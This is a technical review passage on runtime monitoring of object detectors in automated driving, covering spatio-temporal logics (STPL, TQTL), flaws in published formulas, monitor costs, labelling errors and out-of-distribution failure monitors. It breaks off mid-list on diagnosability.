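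The last column shows how the spatial "until" grows. In frame 0, all of q counts, because there are no earlier frames for p to cover. In frame 1, only the part of q that p covered in frame 0 counts, and in frame 2, only the part that p covered in both earlier frames. The result extends from 2 to 4 and from 8 to 10, with an area of 12.

These operators can shorten formulas considerably. Hekmatnejad and colleagues express that objects keep their position and size relative to the camera as

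G ∀id. (Gˢ σ(id) = Fˢ σ(id)).

If the region that an object covers the whole time equals the total region it covers at any time, the object has neither moved nor changed size in the image.

### The cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

In STPL, a variable id₁ bound with @x keeps its frame, so C(id₁) returns the class that the object had in frame x, even after the monitor moves to a later frame. If a variable is bound without @x, functions such as C return the object's attributes in the current frame. To compare an object's earlier and present states, an engineer uses one variable of each kind and requires them to have the same identifier.

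The requirement that an object keep its class until it disappears becomes

G ∀id₁@x. G ∀id₂. (id₁ = id₂ → C(id₁) = C(id₂)).

This leaves out the first half of the original requirement, that every object get a class within 1 second, because SqueezeDet classifies each object as soon as it detects it.

In frame 1, every object that is still present has the class it had in frame 0. In frame 2, object 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian, so an online monitor could report a violation at 0.08 seconds. The change back to cyclist in frame 3 does not undo the violation and counts as a second inconsistency. Object 4, a pedestrian in frame 0, disappears and returns in frame 3 as a car. This also violates the formula, which compares every later frame with the first, however long the gap.

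Because the formula combines "for every" with "if … then", an object's absence from a frame does not violate it. If the engineer had written ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₁) = C(id₂)) instead, every object would also have to stay in view for the rest of the recording, and object 4 would already violate the formula in frame 1.

For a detector that cannot meet the strict requirement, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing it to a correct class in at least four out of five frames. STPL has no operator for counting, but four out of five means that at most one frame is wrong, and a formula can list the possibilities. Let new(id₁) stand for "no object in the previous frame had this identifier", which also holds for every object in frame 0. One way to write the requirement is then

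G ∀id₁@x. (new(id₁) → ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ ∨ ψ₃ ∨ ψ₄),

where each ψₖ ignores one of the four frames that follow the first detection:

ψₖ = G ∀id₂. ((id₁ = id₂ ∧ frame − x ≤ 4 ∧ frame − x ≠ k) → C(id₁) = C(id₂)).

Without ground-truth labels, a detected label can only be judged correct if it matches the one in the first frame. The window also has to start when a new object appears. If a window started in every frame, the one starting at frame 2 would have the wrong label, pedestrian, as its reference, and the correct labels would count as errors.

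In its first five frames, object 2 is labeled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist and pedestrian. Only three of the five labels agree, so the relaxed requirement fails too.

The second error, however, is probably not the detector's. In frame 4, the box labelled object 2 is 107 pixels wide, about half the width of the cyclist's boxes in the other frames. The intersection of this box with object 3 in frame 3 makes up 82 per cent of their union, compared with 43 per cent for object 2 in frame 3. The box almost certainly belongs to object 3, and the detector missed the cyclist in frame 4. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that some objects in the table have the wrong identifiers. With this one corrected, the verdict depends on how the requirement treats a missing object:

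| Identifier in frame 4 | Object 2 in frames 0 to 4 | Missing frame counts as an error? | Four out of five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian | Makes no difference | Violated |
| Corrected | Cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, missing | No | Satisfied |
| Corrected | Cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, missing | Yes | Violated |

The formula above corresponds to "no". The phrase "a correct class in four out of five frames" fits "yes" at least as well, so an engineer translating it has to choose between the two.

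### Objects that vanish, appear or jump

A detector should not lose a clearly visible object in the middle of the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues turn this into a requirement: if an object with a confidence above 0.8 is away from the image borders and missing from the next frame, another object must have covered it. Slightly shortened, the formula is

G ∀id₁@x. ((P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁) ∧ X ∀id₂. id₁ ≠ id₂) → ∃id₃. (id₁ ≠ id₃ ∧ ∃ₛ (σ(id₁) ⊓ (σ(id₃) ⊔ Xˢ σ(id₃))))).

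Here inside(id₁) compares the four edges of the box with fixed margins. The last part requires the vanished object's box to overlap another object's box from either the same frame or the next one. The next frame matters because a van may cover a pedestrian between two images.

The six KITTI frames satisfy this formula trivially, because the only object with a confidence above 0.8 is the car, and it never disappears. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.7 and drops the condition about borders, objects 3 and 5 count as confident objects that vanish after frame 3. The formula still holds, since each of their boxes overlaps with another.

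In both cases the explanation is wrong. Object 3 is still present in frame 4, under the wrong identifier. Object 5, a pedestrian, is supposedly hidden by object 4, a car detected with a confidence of 0.58. The car's box covers 86 per cent of the pedestrian's box, but it vanishes at the same moment. Overlapping boxes do not show which object is in front, or whether both are real. A stricter formula could require the covering object to remain in the next frame, or use estimated distances to check that it is nearer.

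Requirements can also state that a detected object must have been present earlier. In another example by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, a car that approaches on the drivable surface must have been present in the previous frame, farther away. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan and colleagues require any object with a confidence above 0.8 and away from the image margins to have been detected one frame earlier with a confidence above 0.7. A violation can reveal an object that the detector had previously missed. The alarm comes only once the detector has found the object, so for the vehicle that Kaul and colleagues found unmatched for 16 seconds, it would have come after those 16 seconds at the earliest. The *PerceMon* requirement can also cause false alarms, because a distant car that comes within the detector's range on a straight road first appears near the middle of the image.

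Between neighbouring frames, an object's box should not jump. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require every detected car's box to overlap with its first box by at least 10 per cent in the following three frames:

The following formula requires that when a car is first detected, the region it occupies in any of the next three frames where it is detected must overlap its original region by at least 10% of the later region's area: G ∀id₁@x. ((C(id₁) = car ∧ new(id₁)) → G ∀id₂. ((id₁ = id₂ ∧ 1 ≤ frame − x ≤ 3) → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.1 · Area(σ(id₂)))).

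Object 1 is classified as a car in every frame, and its first box covers 100, 94 and 89 per cent of its boxes in frames 1, 2 and 3. Object 4 is first classified as a car in frame 3 and has no later box to compare, so the formula holds.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues report the same verdict, but their printed formula omits the condition that the object be a car. Without that condition, object 3 violates the requirement because its boxes in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap. Counted from the left edge, the box extends from pixel 522 to pixel 632 in frame 0 and from pixel 877 to pixel 972 in frame 1.

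A similar slip in *PerceMon* makes a formula too weak instead of too strong. Balakrishnan and colleagues require each box to overlap with the same object's previous box by 30 per cent and write this, in essence, as ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ → overlap). Choosing any other object in the previous frame as id₂ makes id₁ = id₂ false, which satisfies the formula. Object 3 passes in frame 1 because the car was present in frame 0. It would fail if the formula used "and" instead of "if … then". Specialists in these logics wrote both formulas, so a requirement needs testing on examples with known answers before anyone relies on its verdicts.

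### What a formula says about an absent object

STPL treats every predicate about an object as false in frames where the object is missing. For example, if an engineer selects object 4 in frame 0 and checks its confidence in frame 1, where it is missing, both P(id) > 0.5 and P(id) ≤ 0.5 are false. ¬(P(id) > 0.5) is therefore true, whereas in STL it always has the same truth value as P(id) ≤ 0.5.

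Suppose a requirement says that every pedestrian now in view stays at least 5 metres from the car. An engineer could write this in two ways:

- G ∀id. (C(id) = pedestrian → G (distance(id) ≥ 5))
- G ∀id. (C(id) = pedestrian → G ¬(distance(id) < 5))

The first version fails as soon as any pedestrian leaves the camera's view, so it would raise an alarm on nearly every street. The second holds for a pedestrian whom the detector loses at 6 metres, even if the car then hits that pedestrian. Both follow the rules of the logic, and a reader used to STL would take them for the same requirement.

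The specification can fix this by testing explicitly whether the object is present. The formula ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂) is true exactly when object id₁ is in the current frame. The engineer can then apply the distance requirement only to frames that contain the pedestrian, and use the occlusion requirement to limit when a pedestrian may vanish. A third truth value for missing objects would expose the problem automatically, but the engineer would then have to decide how the monitor should respond to that value.

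### Identities from a tracker

Every formula that compares an object at two different times depends on the condition id₁ = id₂. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker assigns each object a unique and correct identifier throughout the stream. For most of their examples, they also assume that the detector always detects the objects. They say that these assumptions keep the formulas short and that engineers can relax them by writing more complex formulas.

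They assume correct identities because dropping the assumption would require probabilistic reasoning within the logic, which they consider out of scope. They add that only some requirements need the assumption, and that basic checks of objects' relative positions can reveal some wrong identifiers.

The first part of this defence is reasonable. If a tracker were 90 per cent certain that two boxes belonged to the same person, the formula for class consistency could no longer be just true or false. Evaluating it would require a probability for each possible assignment of identifiers, and the number of assignments grows quickly with the number of objects and frames. Some requirements do not refer to identities at all, such as a requirement that all boxes stay within a given part of the image.

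The position checks offer less protection. The overlap requirement, applied to all objects, catches the jump of object 3 between frames 0 and 1 but misses the exchange in frame 4, because the narrow box in that frame lies entirely within the cyclist's box from frame 3. The overlap is therefore 100 per cent, and in frame 5 it is still 49 per cent. Trackers tend to confuse objects that are close together or partly hidden, and in those cases a wrong box still overlaps with the right one. A limit on how fast a box may shrink would help here, since the area falls by 57 per cent from frame 3 to frame 4, but a real object's box can also shrink a lot when another object covers it.

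An incorrect identifier can cause false violations or hide real ones. In the KITTI frames, it makes the monitor register a change of class that the detector did not make. In the Tempe crash, the monitor would have missed the changes of class if the tracker had assigned a new identifier at each one. An engineer who sees a class-consistency violation therefore has to check the boxes before blaming the classifier, and the absence of a violation is evidence about the classifier only to the extent that the tracker is reliable.

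### Related logics up to 2026

STPL gives only Boolean verdicts, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave open whether it can have a meaningful robustness measure. Some parts of a formula have natural margins. For example, an overlap of 12 per cent exceeds a required 10 per cent by 2 percentage points. A change in an object's detected class from cyclist to pedestrian has no such margin, unless the engineer uses the detector's confidence scores, which are not always well calibrated.

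Other logics that use S4u give up some of STPL's expressiveness. STSL, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, combines S4u with STL but has no quantifiers over objects. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) is part of the work on searching recordings for patterns of frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe an earlier version of its language, which applied S4u operators within each frame and omitted quantifiers over objects so that it could run in real time. They propose using this version to find the relevant parts of a very large recording, then checking those parts in detail with an STPL monitor.

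More recent work on spatio-temporal logic addresses other problems. The automata by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) monitor networks with known locations, and *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) covers modelling and model checking. Neither removes STPL's dependence on the tracker's identifiers.

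## What object-level monitors found and what they cost, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the quality of two neural object detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, by monitoring how well their output on video satisfied TQTL properties. The properties needed no labels, so any recorded drive could serve as a test. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Balakrishnan was a doctoral student, quotes him comparing the method to a crash test because it finds errors in advance. He also suggests training the detector further on those errors.

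Comparing detectors without labels measures their consistency, and a detector can become more consistent by reporting fewer objects. For example, a higher confidence threshold can remove the doubtful detections that flicker or change class. A fair comparison therefore also needs the number of objects each detector reported. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a related 2023 proposal by Mallick and colleagues to use TQTL to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather.

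### PerceMon in a driving simulator

*PerceMon* (2021) monitors an object detector while it runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that produces the camera images. YOLO finds the objects in them, and the DeepSORT tracker assigns the identifiers. PerceMon receives this object stream frame by frame and stores only as many frames as the formula needs.

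They simulated two situations in which detectors often fail: a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. The monitor checked the two properties from their paper, one on consistent detections and one on overlapping boxes. Both properties use only the current and previous frames, so the monitor can give a verdict without waiting for later ones.

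The first property, which requires a confident detection to come after one with a confidence above 0.7, can cause false alarms in the pedestrian scenario. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can violate it even if the detector is perfect. A rise in the detector's confidence from 0.69 to 0.81 between two frames can also violate it, even though the detection has improved.

Balakrishnan and colleagues added between 1 and 10 other vehicles to the scenes to measure how the computing time grows:

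| Average number of objects | Consistent detections (µs per frame) | Overlapping boxes (µs per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 540 | 630 |

Even the slowest entry uses about 2 per cent of the 33 milliseconds between two camera images. Each formula has two object variables, so doubling the number of objects from 5 to 10 should multiply the number of combinations by 4, but the measured times rose by factors of 39 and 27, and the paper doesn't explain why. Checking 40 objects would take about 10 milliseconds per frame if the time grew in proportion to the number of combinations beyond 10 objects, but about half a second or more if it kept growing as it did between 5 and 10.

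These times are the paper's only results. It does not report how many violations the monitor found or how many were real errors. The experiment could have measured both, because the simulator has the true position of every object.

### A formula that almost never fails

The property on overlapping boxes has a more basic problem, the misplaced "if … then" in its printed formula. In the notation of STPL, this formula is

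∀id₁@x. Y ∃id₂. (id₁ = id₂ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 · Area(σ(id₁))).

Any other object in the previous frame satisfies the condition. If a pedestrian's box jumps across the image, the check still passes as long as the previous frame also contained a car.

Two changes suggest themselves. One replaces "if … then" with "and", and the other replaces "there exists" with "for every". They differ for objects that have just appeared:

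| Objects in the previous frame | The pedestrian now | As printed | "There exists" with "and" | "For every" with "if … then" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and car | Has moved slightly | True | True | True |
| Pedestrian and car | Has jumped | True | False | False |
| Pedestrian | Has jumped | False | False | False |
| Car | Is new | True | False | True |
| None | Is new | False | False | True |

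The last column fits the purpose best, since a new object has no earlier box to compare. The repaired formula is

∀id₁@x. Y ∀id₂. (id₁ = id₂ → Area(σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂)) ≥ 0.3 · Area(σ(id₁))),

where Y must count as true in the first frame, which has no predecessor. The version with "and" would raise an alarm for every new object, which the other property already does for confident detections.

As printed, the formula can be false only if the previous frame was empty or contained only the object itself. The simulated scenes contained between 2 and 10 objects on average, so if the monitor ran the printed formula, it could hardly have reported a jump. The table also shows that such a mistake is easy to miss, because an engineer who tests the formula on a single pedestrian with a jumping box gets the correct answer, "false", and the mistake appears only when a second object is present.

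A formula is vacuously true on a recording if it holds for a reason unrelated to what the engineer wanted to check. A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with a constant and runs the monitor again. Replacing the overlap condition in the printed formula with "false" leaves only the requirement that the previous frame contain some other object. For a pedestrian who was in that frame with a car and has moved slightly, the verdict is still "true", so it did not depend on the overlap. The same replacement in the repaired formula changes the verdict to "false", which confirms that its original verdict depended on the overlap.

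The vacuity check can also flag a correct formula, since the repaired version is vacuously true for every new object, as it should be. A formula that passes vacuously throughout a long recording is suspect. Testing whether the formula is true on every possible recording is simpler but would not find the mistake, because the printed formula does fail in some cases. Vacuity checks on passing verdicts also miss formulas that are too strict, such as the overlap requirement for cars that omits the condition "is a car". Finding those formulas requires testing them on examples that should pass.

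A recording can satisfy a correct formula without testing it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8 remain a pedestrian for the next second, with confidence above 0.7 and without overlapping another box. The six KITTI frames satisfy this, as they point out, only because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8. The highest value is exactly 0.80, in frame 4. If the threshold were "at least 0.8", the frames would violate the requirement, because the object with the same identifier is a cyclist one frame later. A report of only "satisfied" would not show how close this recording came to a violation.

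The "if … then" under "there exists" also appears in a general template in the STPL paper, although the paper's overlap formula correctly uses "for every". Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that STPL formulas are complex even for experts. PyFoReL, a Python-like language, helps engineers write the formulas and ensures that they are valid STPL. It would not have prevented the mistake in PerceMon, because the printed formula is grammatically correct. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also expect language models to translate requirements into STPL, and conclude that engineers will need debugging tools because the translations cannot be trusted. Two of them published such tools for STL and MTL with Adel Dokhanchi in 2018.

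### Inconsistent labels in KITTI

The most concrete finding of the STPL study concerns human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the labels of the KITTI tracking benchmark as a detector's output and checked them against the occlusion requirement, under which a vanished object must have been covered by another. KITTI's annotators had graded how hidden each object was, using levels such as "partly occluded" and "largely occluded". The paper does not describe how the monitor used these levels. Presumably a "largely occluded" car counted as vanished, so the formula required another labelled object whose box overlapped the car's.

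The monitor found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, it flagged frames 11, 15 and 261. In each, the annotators had changed a car's label from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues judged the new label inconsistent with the other occlusion labels.

The 17 out of 21 are sequences with at least one such label, so this is not an error rate. In sequence 0008, the three frames are less than 1 per cent of the total. Some flagged labels may also be correct. If a tree or a wall hides a car, "largely occluded" is the right label, but KITTI has no boxes for trees and walls, so the monitor finds nothing that covers the car. The paper doesn't report a manual check of all the flagged labels.

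Even a few wrong labels matter when engineers use them as ground truth. Suppose a detector must not miss a visible vehicle nine times in a row, and "largely occluded" vehicles don't count as visible. If a visible vehicle is wrongly labelled "largely occluded", a miss that should count is ignored. A monitor that checks the labels first can flag suspect frames for a person to review, which takes much less work than relabelling the benchmark.

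The formula revealed contradictions in labels made by people, who had time to look at each image and could move back and forth in the recording. No detector was tested, so the result does not show how well any detector works on the road.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also examined labelled scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset with camera and laser data. In one scene, a car is visible in the camera image but has no label because no laser points hit it. In the next frame it has both laser points and a label, so the labels violate the requirement that an approaching car must have been present one frame earlier.

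Another scene has the opposite problem. For two frames, a car hidden from the cameras keeps its box, although the box contains no laser points. A tracker may be designed to do this, to keep track of a car that will soon be visible again. The formula accepts an empty box as long as another car blocks the view, and the recording satisfies it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose both scenes as illustrations, so the scenes do not show how common such labels are.

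### How the offline monitor works

The STPL monitor uses dynamic programming, which means that it solves small parts of a problem once and stores the results for reuse. It starts at the last frame and works backwards, because the value of a future operator in one frame depends on its value in the next:

- G φ holds in frame i if φ holds in frame i and G φ holds in frame i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds in frame i if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds in frame i + 1.

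A single backward pass is enough to evaluate formulas without stored frames. In each frame, the monitor evaluates the smallest parts of the formula first and then combines them. It needs to keep only two values for each part, one for the current frame and one for the next.

The freeze operator makes this slower. The result can depend on which frame the variable x stores, so the monitor repeats the backward pass for every frame x could store. For the six KITTI frames, the passes cover 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 frames, or 21 in total. For 200 frames, the total is 20,100, so the time grows with the square of the recording's length.

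At each of these steps, the monitor may also have to try every assignment of objects to the object variables. With n objects in a frame and k variables, there are nᵏ assignments. The requirement that objects keep their class has two variables, so 20 objects give 400 assignments. The occlusion requirement, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote it, has three variables, so 20 objects give 8,000 assignments and 40 objects give 64,000.

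Altogether, the worst-case time is proportional to

nᵏ · |V| · |φ| · |D|² · K · c,

where |V| is the number of stored time variables, |φ| the size of the formula, |D| the number of frames, K the cost of combining two regions, and c the largest number of frames within any time limit. K depends on how the program stores regions. If it uses lists of rectangles, the intersection of a region of 10 rectangles with another of 10 can have 100 pieces, and repeated operations can make the number grow exponentially. Dividing the image into quadrants, as SpaTeL does, keeps K below a limit set by the resolution. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used lists and merged the pieces after each operation.

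This bound applies only to a restricted part of STPL. Monitoring the full logic is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. STPL inherits this difficulty from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, in which a formula can store several frames and compare them all.

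In the restricted part, no variable may appear inside the scope of a later freeze operator, so a formula can compare an object's current state with its state in one stored frame, but not two. For example, a formula can express that an object never changes class, but not that its confidence always lies between its values in the first two frames, because the monitor would have to store both frames at once. Monitoring time is polynomial only if the number of object variables and the size of the spatial terms stay fixed, since k is an exponent.

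### Measured times

Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the monitor's speed on recordings from Berkeley DeepDrive, another public driving dataset, using a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor. The table gives a selection of their results:

| Requirement | Object variables | 25 frames, up to 20 objects (s) | 200 frames, up to 24 objects (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every box stays within a given area | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
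| Some object moves to the right in the next frame | 2 | 0.132 | 11.31 |
| Every object keeps its box, compared with a stored frame | 2 | 1.25 | 63.52 |
| Every object keeps its box, written with spatial "always" and "eventually" | 1 | 0.006 | 0.176 |
| A vanished object overlaps another | 3 | 2.23 | 46.88 |

How a requirement is written can affect running time more than the choice of computer. Two of the rows express the same requirement. On 200 frames, the version that compares each box with a stored one takes about 360 times as long as the version with spatial operators, which needs neither a stored frame nor a second object variable.

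To isolate the effect of the number of objects, Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the occlusion requirement on artificial 25-frame recordings they created. The check took 0.06, 0.44, 2.4 and 20 seconds with 5, 10, 20 and 40 objects, respectively. Each doubling of the number of objects should multiply the time by 8, and the actual factors were between 5.5 and 8.3.

These times are about 2, 18, 97 and 800 milliseconds per frame. At 30 frames a second, this program could keep up with 10 objects but not with 20. The comparison is rough because an online monitor would work differently, but it qualifies the claim by Hekmatnejad and colleagues that online monitoring is practically feasible for properties with short time limits. Online monitoring with three object variables on a busy street would require a faster program. One improvement would be to look up a matching identifier directly instead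 of trying all 20 objects to find the one for which id₁ = id₂. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest evaluating the assignments in parallel.

For offline use, the length of the recording is the bigger obstacle. An hour at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. If the time to check the occlusion requirement grew with the square of the length, as the worst case allows, checking an hour in one piece would take about five months. But checking this requirement at any frame involves only that frame and the next, so an engineer can cut the recording into pieces of 25 frames that overlap by one. At the measured speed, checking the pieces one after the other would take about three hours. This shortcut doesn't work for a requirement without a time limit, such as "the object never changes class", because an object may stay in view across many pieces.

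### The missing false-alarm rates

Whether such a monitor is usable in a car depends on how often it raises false alarms. Neither *PerceMon* nor the STPL study measures this, and both used detectors from the 2010s. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitor's verdicts with the true states, but they tested it on robots handling objects, and its predicates were defined on learned representations instead of detected objects.

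The monitor in *TRIM*, also from 2026, looks for a detector's failures in the network's internal activations rather than in its list of objects. When the best version caught half of the failures, it raised a false alarm in 24 per cent of the cases without a failure. This rate rose to 50 per cent when it caught 80 per cent of failures, and to 76 per cent when it caught 95 per cent. Using several frames helped only a little. In one comparison with 95 per cent of failures caught, going from one frame to eight lowered the false-alarm rate from 83 to 77 per cent.

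These rates don't apply to temporal properties of detected objects, because different errors violate them. A class-consistency monitor might raise far fewer false alarms, but with 10 objects in view and 30 images a second, it checks more than a million detections an hour. If only one in 100,000 had a harmless change of class, the monitor would still raise about 11 alarms an hour.

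## When the monitor's own inputs may be wrong, 2019 to 2026

If a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, the pedestrian never enters the stream of detected objects, so the miss violates no requirement about consistent classes, overlapping boxes or vanishing objects. A monitor needs evidence from outside that stream to detect the miss. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the neural network's internal activity, in how far an image differs from the training images, and in the outputs of other sensors.

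### Patterns inside the network

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation. In many networks a neuron outputs zero instead of a negative number, so it is either off (zero) or on (positive). Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor from these on-off patterns. After training, they run the network on the training images again and store, for each class, the patterns of all correctly classified images in a layer close to the output. In operation, the monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern matches none of those stored for the predicted class.

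On-off patterns discard the size of each activation. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses this information by storing the smallest and largest activation of each neuron for each class. For each class, these limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a prediction if the activations lie inside the predicted class's box.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons and nine training inputs from two classes. If the classes are pedestrians and cyclists, the two monitors store the following:

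| Class | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | On-off patterns | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | on-on | 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Cyclist | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | on-on, off-on | 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose a new image produces the activations (0.20, 0.40) and the network predicts "cyclist". The cyclist class includes the on-on pattern, so the on-off monitor accepts the prediction. The box monitor rejects it because 0.20 is five times the largest value neuron 1 reached for any cyclist in training. If the activations are (0, 0.46) and the prediction is "pedestrian", both monitors raise a warning.

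Both monitors reject too many ordinary images if they accept only what occurred in training. Cheng and colleagues therefore let their monitor also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. In the example, a tolerance of one neuron makes the monitor accept the pattern off-on for pedestrians. For cyclists it adds both missing patterns, so the monitor can no longer warn about that class. Henzinger and colleagues can instead enlarge their boxes by a percentage. They also divide the activations of a class into clusters and give each cluster its own box, so that the empty space between clusters stays outside the boxes.

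Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They give their results as percentages, which correspond to these counts for the 10,000 test images, 119 of which the network misclassified:

| Neurons that may differ | Images flagged | Misclassified images among them | Share of all misclassified images | Correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
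| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

They emphasise the last row, where nearly a third of the warnings are justified, but at that setting the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. For German traffic signs, they monitored only the stop sign. With a tolerance of three neurons, 54.54 per cent of the flagged images were misclassified. The published percentages are consistent with 6 justified warnings out of 11 in a set of 240 images, and 11 warnings are too few for a reliable rate.

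To test whether monitors could reject unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them images from all of its classes. They plot detection and false-alarm rates for each number of known classes but give no overall figure. On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits and raised fewer false alarms than a tighter geometric shape in one layer, and checking took 2 seconds instead of 121. To simulate a monitor with enough training data, they also used the test images of known classes to build the boxes, and false alarms disappeared. This result was guaranteed, because a box monitor accepts every input used to build its boxes.

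In both methods the monitor checks a class that the network has predicted, so it has nothing to check when the network misses a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues expect their method to work for detectors such as YOLO, which divides the image into a grid and proposes objects for each cell. To catch a miss, the monitor would have to learn which patterns are normal for a cell where the network finds nothing. Street backgrounds vary far more than stop signs, so the set of normal patterns might have to be so large that it also included the patterns of many missed pedestrians.

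### Scores for unfamiliar images

A monitor can measure how much the whole image differs from the training images instead of checking each prediction. One common score uses nearest neighbours. An engineer runs the detector on each training image and stores a vector of its averaged activations. In operation, the monitor computes the same kind of vector for the new image and measures its distance to the fifth-nearest stored vector. If the five smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.7. Using only the nearest vector would give 0.2, and one odd training image could then make a whole group of unusual images look familiar.

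A score above a threshold can serve as the predicate "this frame is unfamiliar". A single blurred image should not trigger an alarm, so an engineer might require at least three of the last five frames to be unfamiliar. As with the requirement for a correct class in four out of five frames, the formula joins the possibilities with "or", here the ten ways to choose three frames out of five.

The robustness of this formula is the third-largest of the five margins, because the three frames with the largest margins form the best of the ten possible groups of three. With a threshold of 0.6 and scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the margins are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The third-largest is 0.1, which is positive, so the alarm sounds.

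The benefit of this rule depends on whether errors in neighbouring frames are independent. At one setting, *TRIM*'s monitor caught half of the failures in single frames and raised a false alarm in 24 per cent of the other frames. If the errors were independent, the three-out-of-five rule would lower the false-alarm rate to about 9 per cent and still catch half of the failures. If the score is wrong in all five frames or in none, the rule changes nothing. Consecutive images of a street are very similar, and *TRIM* found only a small benefit from using several frames, which suggests that its errors were far from independent.

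The more basic problem is that a detector can miss an object in a familiar scene, such as a pedestrian behind a van on a street much like those in its training data, and can work perfectly on an unfamiliar but empty road. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured the consequences for YOLOv8 on everyday photographs, in which the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. The paper tested several scores for rejecting suspicious images, each at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With three unfamiliarity scores, including the one based on nearest neighbours, the detector still found only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent of the people in the remaining images.

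Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. They trained it on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's activations with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image if the two do not match. However, the figure excludes people in rejected images, and a car still has to drive through the difficult parts of a street.

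The advantage also shrank on images unlike the training data. Zimmermann and colleagues claim that their monitor outperforms the unfamiliarity scores "by large margins" on such images, but their own results don't support this:

| Images | New monitor (% of people found in accepted images) | Nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 84.5 | 65.1 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 71.4 | 68.3 |
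| Sketches | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds, including the two above | 34.2 | 32.8 |

*TRIM* tested a nearest-neighbour score on laser scans from nuScenes. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. When a failure was compared with a frame that was not one, the failure had the higher score in 61.7 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. The best of the trained monitors reached 70.4 per cent. The detector's confidence did worse than guessing, at 43.6 per cent, probably because failures tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest confidence in the frame.

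With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of failures, the nearest-neighbour score raised a false alarm in 87 per cent of the frames without a failure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, puts the false alarm rate of a detector with no useful information at about 95 per cent. Because only 15 per cent of the frames contained a failure, just one in four of the alarms from *TRIM*'s best monitor was genuine, roughly, even when it caught only half of the failures.

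These scores are therefore too weak to justify stopping a car on their own, but they may still be useful as one input among several. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors also check the sensor data, the context, the data flow between components, and the model's response time and outputs. Engineers can also use the scores without triggering an alarm. Cheng and colleagues suggest counting unseen patterns over a longer period, because an increase may indicate that conditions have changed and the network needs an update.

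### How many faults a comparison can identify

If a car's radar detects an object that its camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, and the monitor can flag the error without ground truth. It needs more comparisons to determine which one is wrong. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers that test each other. They represent the perception system as a graph whose nodes are modules, such as a detector or a position estimator. An arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second. Tests by a working module always give the correct result, while tests by a faulty one may give any result.

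A system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than *t* are faulty. For *n* modules, this is the case exactly when three conditions hold:

- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other modules test each module.
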